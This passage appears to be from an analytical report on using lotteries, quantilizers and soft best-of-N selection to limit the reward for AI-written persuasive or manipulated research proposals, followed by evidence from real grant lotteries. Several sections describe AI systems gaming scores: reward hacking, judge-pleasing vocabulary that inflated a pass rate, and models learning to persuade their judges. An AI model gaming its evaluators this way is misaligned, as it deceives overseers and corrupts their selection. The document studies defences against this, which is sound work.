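But this bound covers only one swayed reviewer, and a persuasive text reaches all of them. If *m* reviewers each raise their score by *d*, the limit becomes L·m·d/2. With five reviewers and L = 1/5, the slope is 0.5. If one reviewer adds a point on a scale from 1 to 10, the proposal's chance of selection rises by at most 1.1 percentage points. If all five add a point, it can rise by 5.6 points, and if all five move from the bottom of the scale to the top, it can rise by 50. Smoothness therefore protects well against one biased or corrupt reviewer but much less against writing that works on everyone. If the reviewers are five copies of the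 same AI model, a text that sways one would probably sway them all.

A gentler slope lowers these limits but ignores more of what judges know. Goldberg and colleagues measure that cost as *regret*, the difference between the total score of the top *k* proposals and the expected total score of those the lottery selects. When scores are review averages, the worst-case regret is at most

k(1 − k/n)/(2L·r),

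where *n* is the number of proposals. With 20 slots, 200 proposals and L·r = 1, this comes to 9, compared with 18 for a uniform draw. No rule with the same smoothness can guarantee less than 8.1, so the ramp is close to the best available. It also did better than softmax selection, a common alternative whose probabilities rise exponentially with the score, on all the review data the researchers tried.

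Regret is calculated as if the judges' scores were correct, though, so a lottery incurs regret when it passes over a manipulated proposal that judges rated highly. The bound therefore gives the loss from using a lottery when the judges are right, but overstates that loss when manipulation has fooled them.

### The running example under each rule

Suppose the ten manipulated proposals score 1.0, the 90 acceptable honest ones 0.7 and the 100 hopeless ones 0.2. The table shows how many of each kind receive one of the 20 slots on average. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much higher a manipulated proposal's chance of a slot is than if judges had recognized it as hopeless.

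| Rule | Manipulated | Acceptable | Hopeless | Reward for persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Top ten accepted, ten drawn from the acceptable | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Threshold and uniform draw | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, *w* = 0.5 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 0 | 34 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, *w* = 0.2 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Uniform draw from all 200 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

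The steeper ramp looks worse than ranking because its expected total score from the judges is 15 instead of 17. But with the ramp, about two-thirds more of the acceptable honest proposals get checked.

The plain threshold does best in this example because no honest proposal scores near the threshold and the manipulated ones gain nothing from their perfect scores. The ramp is more useful when many proposals score just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, raising a proposal's score from 0.49 to 0.50 increases its chance of selection by about 20 percentage points, while on a ramp with slope 0.5 the increase is at most half a percentage point. A curve that is flat at the top therefore suits a group worried about a few highly persuasive proposals, while a gradual rise suits one worried about widespread slight exaggeration. A group could also combine the two by letting the chance of selection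 rise gradually to a ceiling well below 100%.

### Incentives when persuasion is costly

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of manipulation. A lower reward might also reduce manipulation, and economists and computer scientists have studied when this happens. Their work concerns grant applicants, students and websites, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model how much effort researchers put into grant proposals. Each researcher has an idea of value *v* and chooses how strong a proposal to write, *x*. Writing costs g(v)·h(x), which rises with the strength of the proposal and falls with the value of the idea, because good ideas are easier to argue for. The researcher chooses *x* to maximize

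(v₀ + v)·η(x) − (1 − s)·g(v)·h(x),

where η(x) is the chance of funding, v₀ is a private benefit such as promotion, and *s* is the share of the writing effort that has scientific value in itself. If reviewers judge strength perfectly, everyone who applies writes to exactly the same strength, just enough to win, and everyone else stays out. Effort gathers at the threshold, as persuasion does.

A lottery among qualifying proposals multiplies the first term by the chance that a qualifier wins, and researchers reduce their effort by the same factor. If 45% of proposals qualify but only 15% win, applicants put in a third of the effort they would in a contest that funded all 45%. The lottery funds somewhat weaker ideas on average than a contest for the 15% would, but wastes less effort. Gross and Bergstrom found that in a contest with few awards, the wasted effort can rival the value of the funded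 research. Their numerical examples use illustrative values, but the proportional reduction in effort holds generally in the model. Lotteries with several tiers, each with its own chance of winning, fall between a contest and a single-tier lottery.

Reducing the effort spent on proposals can also reduce useful work. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) analyzed a survey of 2,640 professors at American universities, who expected to spend about seven hours a week seeking funding. Among professors who expected similar funding, those who planned to spend more time seeking it did not plan significantly less research. Myers suggests that preparing an application may improve the research itself. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the figures are the professors' own forecasts and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey. But the concern applies to any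 rule that makes selection depend less on a proposal's score. A lottery that reduces the reward for polishing an AI proposal also reduces the reward for running a preliminary experiment that would improve it.

A lottery is one way to make selection depend less on scores. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the general problem of how much weight to give data that people can manipulate. A decision-maker wants to match each person's treatment to a true quality η but sees only

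x = η + m·β·γ.

Here β is the weight the decision-maker puts on the data, γ is the person's ability to game it, and *m* measures how easy gaming is for everyone. Greater weight leads to more gaming. The effort required rises with the square of the exaggeration, so large exaggerations take disproportionately more effort than small ones.

In their main numerical example, a naive decision-maker gives the data a weight of 1. Their formula gives an average squared error of 1 for that weight, no better than ignoring the data. A decision-maker who keeps updating the weight as people respond settles at 0.68, which cuts the error to 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29, because lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely harms the use of the data but noticeably reduces gaming. Most of the benefit thus comes from accounting for gaming at all, and a little more comes from deliberately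 underusing the data.

The loss in this model occurs because people differ in their ability to game the evaluation. If every proposal were exaggerated equally, judges could subtract the exaggeration and recover the true order. A group choosing among AI proposals is therefore at risk when some systems or training runs produce much more persuasive work than others.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, come closest to a theory of partial lotteries. A judge publishes a rule f(x) that gives the probability of accepting someone with feature *x*, such as a test score. People then change their feature from *x* to *x′* whenever the gain in probability exceeds the cost, c(x, x′). Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. Under simple assumptions about costs, they prove that some most efficient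 rule satisfies

f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′)

for every pair of features. The curve never rises faster than the cost of climbing it, so nobody games it. For the Clipped Linear Lottery, this suggests a slope *w* below the cost of raising an average score, measured against the value of a slot.

Their example has two groups of equal size, an unqualified one at feature value 1 and a qualified one at 2. Moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equal to half the value of acceptance. If the judge accepts everyone at 2 and nobody at 1, the unqualified all move to 2 and the judge is right half the time. If the judge still accepts everyone at 2 but also accepts people at 1 with probability 0.5, moving has no net benefit, so the unqualified stay at 1 and accuracy rises to 75%.

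Raising the acceptance threshold sometimes works as well as randomness. In another example, features run from 1 to 100, people at 50 or above are qualified, and each point of exaggeration cancels a third of the benefit of acceptance. A threshold of 52 keeps out everyone unqualified, though qualified people at 50 and 51 must exaggerate to reach it. But if each point cancelled only 1/300 of the benefit, the threshold would have to be 300 points above the best unqualified person, which is well off the scale.

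The lottery also has to be binding. Once people stop gaming their features, those features are accurate, and the judge would do better to drop the lottery and accept exactly those who look qualified. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomized rule more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. A research group would be tempted to make an exception whenever the draw passed over an impressive proposal, and if authors expected exceptions, the old reward for persuasion would return. Braverman and Garg suggest that deliberately giving judges noisier information may be easier to sustain, because judges cannot use information they never see. In some of their examples, adding noise makes a fixed rule more accurate.

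### When persuasion costs almost nothing

An AI system can write a more persuasive version of a proposal for a few cents, which undermines the deterrence in all of these models. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest, cheaper writing would lead applicants to strengthen their proposals until the cost mattered again. The contest can still separate good ideas from bad ones if good ideas remain easier to argue for and proposals can always be made stronger. If an AI system can make a top-scoring case for any idea, scores no longer distinguish good ideas from bad ones.

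Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight on the data falls to zero as manipulation becomes unlimited. In their example, reducing the effort of manipulation tenfold lowers the weight from 0.59 to 0.16, and reducing it a hundredfold lowers the weight to 0.04. Braverman and Garg's two-group example shows the same pattern. If the effort of moving offsets a fraction *c* of the value of acceptance, the judge can accept people at 1 with probability 1 − *c* without tempting them to move, and accuracy is (1 + *c*)/2. At *c* = 0.1 that is 55%, barely better than a coin toss. The best rule in theory is then close to a uniform draw, because the scores carry little information.

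With 20 slots and a pool of 100, each proposal has a 20% chance of selection, however little effort its argument took to write. When that effort is small, the lottery no longer discourages manipulation, but it still limits how many checks a given number of manipulated proposals can take up. This protection weakens as manipulated proposals fill the pool, and near-copies are easy to write and submit in large numbers.

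Training complicates the comparison with human applicants, because an AI system learns habits from what its developers reward rather than weighing the effort of each exaggeration. If developers reward selection, a flatter curve gives persuasive wording a smaller advantage in training, and rewards for passing verification may then outweigh it. But even a small advantage could add up over many rounds if nothing counteracts it. None of these models describes that process, so how far a lottery would change what an AI system learns is unknown.

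Some kinds of evidence remain hard to fake even when prose is easy to produce. A working program or a machine-checked proof is harder to produce for a bad idea than a confident paragraph is. In Frankel and Kartik's result on data that people can manipulate, the best weight to give the data rises as manipulation gets harder. A group could therefore use harder-to-fake evidence to decide who enters the pool and give the writing little or no weight. That would restore some of the difficulty that the theory relies on, at least in fields where such evidence exists.

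## How much harm false scores can do under random choice

A random draw can limit the damage from false scores even when nobody knows which scores are false or how far off they are. The proof is for the quantilizer, a rule that sorts a reference set of actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed it in 2016 to restrain AI systems that pursue a goal too literally. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market might choose a strategy that crashes the market, because its score counts only the money. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the idea, suggests weighting the actions in the reference set by how likely a person is to take them.

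### The quantilizer's guarantee

Let d_i be the probability of drawing item *i* from the whole reference set. A quantilizer gives items below the top fraction no chance, and it divides the probability of the rest by *q* so that the total is still 1. An item's new probability, p_i, therefore satisfies

p_i ≤ d_i / q.

If choosing item *i* does harm h_i, which is never negative, then multiplying both sides by h_i and adding up over all items gives

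Σ_i p_i·h_i ≤ (1/q)·Σ_i d_i·h_i.

A random draw from the top-scoring tenth of the proposals has at most 10 times the expected harm of a random draw from the whole set, and a draw from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. This limit holds however the scores rank the proposals, even if a manipulator wrote the scores.

In the running example, 5% of the proposals are manipulated. If the group draws from the top half, manipulated proposals make up at most 2 × 5% = 10% of the draws, or 2 of the 20 slots, as in the earlier threshold draw. They reach that limit because the judges gave all of them top scores. A smaller *q* raises the limit. If the group draws from the top quarter, they get four slots. The top tenth contains only 20 proposals for 20 slots, so the draw selects all of them, just as ranking would.

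Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a rule can make each item at most 1/q times as likely, it does best by raising the top-scoring item to its limit, then the next, until no probability is left, as a quantilizer does.

However, the guarantee only limits the average harm. When the group draws 20 of the top 100 proposals, there is about a 90% chance that it draws at least one manipulated proposal. This does little harm if the group checks the proposals it draws before using them, but without that check, a single bad proposal could do lasting damage. Expected harm also adds up over repeated draws, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

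### When scores are too low as well as too high

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Carey divides an action's true value into its score, *U*, and a hidden part that the score misses. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −*k* in the reference set. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

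E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is the expected score of the action it picks.

The guarantee weakens if some items are better than their scores suggest. If the hidden part can be as high as *c*, the lower limit falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. Underrated items can offset harmful ones in the reference set's average, making the set look safe. The draw then leaves out the underrated items, because their scores are low, and keeps the harmful ones. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only a draw from the entire reference set has any guarantee. Persuasion mostly raises scores, which the guarantee allows for, but judges who undervalue unfamiliar ideas would weaken the quantilizer's protection.

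Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and an agent trained on that score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. They did better than the score-maximizing agent on all three tasks, but only one of them, which used the top 1% of demonstrations on the hopping task, clearly did better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's agents learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated a quantilizer, which may explain part of the gap. Still, limiting the harm from false scores is of little use if selecting by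 score gives no better results than an ordinary draw.

### The corrupted-reward theorem

The quantilizer's guarantee does not determine how large the pool should be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a threshold for agents that learn from numerical rewards. Each state an agent can be in has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward. The two match except in a share *c* of the states, where the observed reward may be anything. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least the threshold δ, and stays there. Its *regret* is the average true reward it loses per step compared with an agent that knows every true reward.

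The theorem assumes that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states must therefore be worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must be worth 0.9 or more. The pool then contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states, so corrupted states make up at most c/(1 − δ) of it. In the worst case these are worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward is at least

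δ·(1 − c/(1 − δ)).

This is largest when δ = 1 − √c, which gives

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √c)².

The table applies the formula to several levels of corruption.

| Corrupted share of all states | Best threshold | Largest corrupted share of the pool | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 22% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |

Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1. So can an agent that knows some rewards are corrupted and tries to infer the true ones, because it still settles on the state that seems best and cannot test that state. Randomness helps because corruption tends to occur in the states a maximizer chooses. Everitt and colleagues note that choosing at random would achieve nothing if corrupted states were scattered by chance.

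The limit on regret is very good when corruption is rare but unimpressive at the 5% of the running example. The assumption about rewards implies an average true reward of at least 0.5, so an agent that ignored the scores and picked a state at random would have a regret of at most 0.5. The theorem's limit is higher than that once corruption exceeds about 8.6%. Actual regret should usually be lower than the theorem's limit, because the proof treats every honest state in the pool as if it only just reached the threshold.

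The assumption is also hard to meet for research proposals. The running example violates it because half the proposals are hopeless. In fields where a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, a high threshold leaves a small pool that manipulated proposals can dominate. The agent must also be able to reach any state and stay there, which Everitt and colleagues admit is rarely possible outside simple problems. This condition is less of a problem for proposals because a group can pick any of them directly.

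### Many routes to the same bad outcome

Softmax selection does not have this guarantee. Neither does *epsilon-greedy* selection, which takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Everitt and colleagues give an example with one good state, whose true and observed rewards are both slightly below 1, and one corrupted state, whose observed reward is 1 and true reward is 0. One action leads to the good state and all the others lead to the corrupted one. With 100 actions, even a completely random action ends in the corrupted state 99% of the time. A quantilizer that chooses randomly between the two states picks the good one half the time.

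The difference comes from what is being drawn. A quantilizer that drew from the 100 actions would fail too, because 99% of its reference set would be corrupted. A group choosing proposals faces the same problem if a model submits 99 versions of one bad idea, so it should first draw an idea and then draw a version of it. But deciding which proposals express the same idea takes judgment, and a manipulator could disguise the copies.

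Everitt and colleagues also ran a small simulation comparing quantilizers with Q-learning, a standard method that here used epsilon-greedy selection. An agent moved around a grid with one corrupted tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Ordinary tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
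|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an unlucky draw left the agent on the corrupted tile. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, which was the best choice with four goal tiles but the worst with one. Most tiles are worth only 0.1, which violates the theorem's assumption and makes the number of good options matter a great deal.

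### Where the pool should end

A quantilizer works when many items combine a high score with little harm, and the harmful ones are a small group at the very top. The pool then has to be small enough to leave out mediocre items and large enough to include plenty of good ones. In the running example, the top 5% contains only manipulated proposals. The top half works best, but we know that only because we are told where the acceptable proposals end, which a real group would have to guess. If every high-scoring item is harmful, no *q* helps and the group needs a better way of scoring.

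A group could instead choose at random from all proposals that score close to the maximum. In the boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and scored only about 20% more than a boat that won the race. A threshold 20% below the top score would therefore include many honest winning strategies. But a manipulator can raise this threshold by inflating the top score. With the scores used earlier (1.0 for manipulated proposals and 0.7 for acceptable ones), a pool of everything within 20% of the top score contains only the ten manipulated proposals. Choosing from a fixed fraction of the proposals is safer because inflating the top score further does not shrink the pool.

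### When the reference set is manipulated

The bound is a multiple of the harm already in the reference set, so it offers little protection if many of the proposals in that set are manipulated. If 30% of the proposals are manipulated, they can make up 60% of the top half, from which the draw is made. Once the manipulated share reaches *q*, the fraction kept for the draw, manipulated proposals can fill the whole draw and the bound gives no protection. This could happen if a model has learned to persuade its judges and uses the same manipulation in every proposal it writes.

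*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar case in a working system that revised a model's standing instructions to raise its scores. One revision increased the pass rate an AI judge gave the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but its precision in identifying defects had not changed. Since the instructions also applied to later outputs, choosing randomly among those outputs would not have avoided this way of raising scores.

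The reference set must therefore come from a source that the manipulator does not control. It could consist of human proposals or the outputs of a model that was never trained on these judges' ratings. Limiting who may submit proposals can also help. But a quantilizer never chooses anything outside its reference set, so the group may lose ideas that only its newest system could produce.

Counting bits shows how much of the problem the final draw can address. A quantilizer scores roughly as well as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its choice in log₂(1/q) bits. In a fixed list of plans in random order, about one plan in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction *q*. The optimizer will probably find one within the first few multiples of 1/q places, and it can give that plan's position in about log₂(1/q) bits. The comparison also works in reverse if simple plans carry more weight in the reference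 set. The best plan that fits in *n* bits then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the set, so a quantilizer with *q* a little smaller than that must do at least as well.

This is a serious objection to using quantilizers to control a very capable AI that chooses among all possible plans. Drawing from the top millionth is like letting a perfect optimizer send a 20-bit message. If a short message can start a dangerous program, the randomness offers little safety beyond the limit on the message's length. The quantilizer's own bound supports the same conclusion, because it is very loose when *q* is small.

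The objection is weaker when a group chooses among 200 finished proposals, but it does show that the lottery's benefit is limited. Taking the top tenth applies 3.3 bits of selection for high scores, while drawing at random from the top half applies one, so the lottery removes a little over two bits. Training on judges' ratings may already have applied far more selection than that, and a random draw at the end cannot undo it.

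### Soft selection among a model's answers

The most direct tests on AI outputs involve choosing among several answers from the same model. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes *N* answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This is plain ranking with one slot. If the reward model gives misleading top scores to 5% of answers, a set of 50 contains at least one such answer 92% of the time, in which case best-of-N returns one.

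More answers can therefore make the result worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss compared with a good answer. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

C/N + ε·√N.

*C* is larger when the model seldom writes good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error. Writing more answers shrinks the C/N term because a good one is more likely to be among them, but writing a hundred times as many makes the error term ten times as large. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

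Their remedy is a random rule that accepts an answer with a probability that is zero up to a cutoff score and then rises linearly with the score, much like the ramp of the Clipped Linear Lottery. Like a quantilizer, the rule also limits how much more likely any answer can become, and that limit does not grow with *N*. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N became more accurate at first and then less accurate as *N* increased, while the random rule kept its gains.

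*Soft best-of-N* is a simpler alternative. It returns answer *i*, with score r_i, with probability

e^(λ·r_i) / Σ_j e^(λ·r_j).

At λ = 0 this is a uniform draw, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. For values between these extremes, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its average score approaches that of an ideal compromise between high scores and the model's usual behavior, with a relative gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If scores run from 0 to 1, no answer becomes more than

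N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−λ))

times as likely as it was without selection. With 50 answers and λ = 2, that is 6.6 times, compared with up to 50 times for best-of-N. Misleading answers that make up 5% of the model's output can then be at most 33% of what the system returns, instead of 92%. With unlimited answers the cap is still only 7.4.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the scores accurate except near the top, where a higher score meant a worse answer. When only the top 5% of scores were misleading, the best λ raised the true reward by about 10% over best-of-N, starting at around 50 answers. They also trained small reward models on comparisons in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In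 cases where the true reward under best-of-N peaked and then declined, soft selection with a well-chosen λ kept it at the peak. Where higher scores meant worse answers throughout, the best λ was zero.

Finding the best λ takes some knowledge of true quality, and Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method needs a sample of answers with both scores and true rewards. For research proposals, that means using some slots for calibration. The right setting also depends on how good the judges are. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that with a weak reward model, answers got worse as *N* became large, and softer selection reduced the decline. Its theory favors best-of-N when the scores are accurate, because randomness then only causes good answers to be passed over.

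These experiments resemble the problem more closely than grant lotteries do, but their reference sets contained unusually few misleading answers. The models had not learned to persuade the reward models that scored them, so any misleading answers were accidental. Several of the models were also small, with one to two billion parameters. A proposal writer trained against its judges could make misleading answers common, and the cap would then protect much less.

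*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the scores instead of randomizing the choice. It subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that look unlike the model's typical output, on the assumption that reward models make their worst errors on unfamiliar material. This could catch a strange answer that exploits a fault in the scoring, but it is less promising against persuasion because a manipulated proposal can look ordinary. The quantilizer's bound does not depend on anyone recognizing such a proposal.

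## What grant lotteries have shown

Research funders have awarded some grants by lottery since 2013, so they have the longest experience with partial lotteries for real proposals. Their record is only indirect evidence about AI, because the applicants were people and the evaluations seldom tested for manipulation.

### Why funders began drawing lots

Reviewers often disagree about the same application. One measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, is close to 1 when reviewers give the same application nearly the same rating, and close to 0 when their ratings of it differ as much as ratings of different applications. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programs at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and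 Nagaraj put typical agreement at about 0.17 on a related scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, and say that different reviewers would reverse a quarter of funding decisions.

Reviewers have the most trouble agreeing on which good applications to fund. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about fundability for 81–82% of the poorer applications but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise did not help. The pattern depends partly on where the funding line sits on the scale, because the pairs' scores differed more for the poorer applications. Still, it supports setting a threshold and then drawing lots among the applications that pass, since experts would need to agree on which applications to exclude but not on how to rank the rest.

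Discussion does little to make different review panels agree. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores. In panels modeled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, Pier and colleagues found in 2017 that discussion brought the members of a panel closer together but moved different panels further apart. Wang also cites a 2018 paper by Pier and colleagues for the possibility that disagreement between reviewers is just noise. Luck then affects which proposals are funded. When researchers simulated different reviewers for 2,705 Australian applications, 59% of the 620 funded applications sometimes missed out, and only 9% of all the applications were funded every time.

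*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found high agreement among reviewers of earlier EU fellowships and training grants, perhaps partly because the proposals were strong. When reviewers do disagree, the cause is hard to find. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, testing factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise, and found mostly small effects.

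Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, used evidence of this kind to argue for a modified lottery, in which reviewers identify the most meritorious applications and a draw picks the winners. They thought panels could not rank such applications accurately, and that bias did more damage when few applicants could win. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, added that a major obstacle was political, because government agencies are reluctant to admit that peer review cannot reliably sort applications. They also wrote that experts are "little better than a random selection process" at predicting success.

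Wang's own results suggest this goes too far. Wang compared rules for accepting a few more of the 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, judging each rule by the papers' later citations. Over two years of citations, choosing the papers with the highest average review scores beat a random draw at all four numbers of extra places tested. The scores therefore still held useful information about papers below the cutoff, which a draw would have ignored. The comparison puts lotteries at a disadvantage, because funders usually remove weak applications before drawing, and reviewers of a finished paper can see its results.

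### How the schemes work

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first public funder to try a lottery, according to Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues in *Research funder's handbook*. Its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, support early ideas that could transform health research. Three reviewers read each anonymous application. They give no scores and decide only whether the idea is transformative, which takes a unanimous vote, and whether it is viable, which takes a majority. The council uses a spreadsheet to put the applications that pass in random order, then funds them from the top until the money runs out.

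Gross and Bergstrom's contest model predicts that applicants will put in less effort when grants are drawn by lottery from the applications that pass review. Yet 75% of applicants who answered a survey said they had spent no less time on their applications, which still had to get past the reviewers.

In 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation added a draw to Experiment!, a program that gave up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering. A jury of eight to ten people removed the weak proposals and then chose its favorites, usually 15 to 20. Staff and jurors then drew the same number from all the sound proposals, including the favorites, and did not replace any favorite that came up. The foundation did not tell winners how they had won. About half of the grants still went to the proposals that most impressed the jury, so the draw reduced the reward for persuasion only in the other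 half. The Austrian Science Fund adopted much the same design for its 1000 Ideas Programme, with up to 12 projects from the jury and 12 from the draw.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties. In its 2019 pilot with postdoctoral fellowships, when panels could not separate the applications near the cutoff, they put numbered slips in opaque capsules and drew them from a transparent bowl on video. The panels found it hard to decide by eye which applications belonged in the draw, so the foundation developed the statistical method of Heyard and colleagues. The foundation now allows draws in all its schemes.

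The British Academy relies on chance much more. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked Small Research Grant applications against a quality threshold, and a draw among those that pass has decided the awards. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that the applicant pool has grown by about 70%, from around 600 applications before the draw was introduced to over 1,100 in the latest round. About 60% pass the threshold, so roughly 660 enter the draw, which is more than the total number that used to apply. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used two of the academy's fellowship programs as a comparison and found about 500 additional applicants a year, so a general rise in applications probably does not explain the growth.

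A German foundation for innovation in higher education put the draw before peer review. Applicants to its Freiraum program submit an outline of up to 1,500 characters, a draw picks 500 of them to write full proposals, and reviewers choose among those. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 the reviewers funded 152 of the 461 proposals they received. An eligible outline had about a 9% chance in the draw, however well it was written. A persuasive proposal could still win over the reviewers afterward, but persuasion could raise an applicant's overall chance of funding by at most about nine percentage points.

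The table shows how much of each applicant pool entered a draw.

| Scheme | Applications | Entered the draw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss fellowships, 2019 pilot | 296 | 12 | 4% |
| Austrian 1000 Ideas, first call | 401 | 31 | 8% |
| Volkswagen Experiment!, average round from 2017 | about 690 | 45–85 | 7–12% |
| British Academy, latest round | over 1,100 | about 660 | 60% |
| Freiraum, 2024 | 6,033 | 5,792 | 96% |

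The Swiss draw affected so few applicants that it can hardly have changed the reward for persuasion. The funder also saw no increase in applications.

### Who won and what it cost

Most evaluations looked at diversity. At the British Academy, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 11% of awards before the draw and 17% after it. But their share of applications rose by the same amount, from 13% to 19%, so the change came mostly from who applied. In the Volkswagen program, women led about one in six funded projects before 2017 and one in four afterward, in line with their share of applicants. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, attributes the increase to age, because the draw helped early-career researchers, more of whom are women.

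In the Freiraum program, women's share of grants rose from 38.0% in 2022 to 46.6% in 2023 and 47.4% in 2024, while their share of applications rose from 40.8% to about 45%. The 2022 round worked on a first-come, first-served basis before peer review, so this is not a comparison with ordinary peer review. A race to apply may itself deter people with little free time. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the increase in grants reached the usual level of significance only because Luebber and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for a rise.

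They estimated that applying and reviewing cost €4.2 million in 2024, 68% less than the €13.1 million they calculated for ordinary review of full proposals. Most of the saving came from people writing fewer proposals. An AI system writes proposals for almost nothing, so a laboratory that drew lots among AI proposals would save only the reviewers' time.

### How the drawn projects turned out

The Volkswagen program provides the most direct comparison between projects drawn by lot and projects chosen deliberately. Knoke reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the program, concluded that greater diversity had not lowered quality. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, an account of a 2025 talk by Bischler, reports similar results for patents and careers.

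The groups were too small to support such a firm conclusion. Röbbecke and Simon, who evaluated the program, count 117 grants from 2017 onward in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (2023), about half of them chosen by lottery. Even if the comparison included all of them, each group had only about 58 projects. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the gap is about 25 percentage points or more, such as 60% against 35%. It would probably miss a gap of 10 points. Whether a project published anything is also a crude measure of its quality, and the Volkswagen Foundation itself warned that such varied projects would be hard to compare.

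New Zealand's draw made it possible to compare winners and losers from the same pool. A study involving HERC, a health economics center at the University of Oxford, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those with funding published at 0.95 times the rate of those without (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39), and the ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). With intervals this wide, the study could reliably detect only an increase of roughly 50% to 70%, and Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results inconclusive. The results concern the effect of the money and do not show whether a panel would have chosen better projects.

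*Funding high-risk research*, Vingre's evaluation of Austria's 1000 Ideas program, found that the draw changed which proposals won. It reports that funding depended less on applicants' past citations than in the fund's conventional program, and that citations of the resulting work varied more. But reviewers in 1000 Ideas also read anonymous applications and looked for risky ideas, and either practice could have produced the same differences without a draw. Vingre gives no group sizes, so the smallest detectable difference is unclear.

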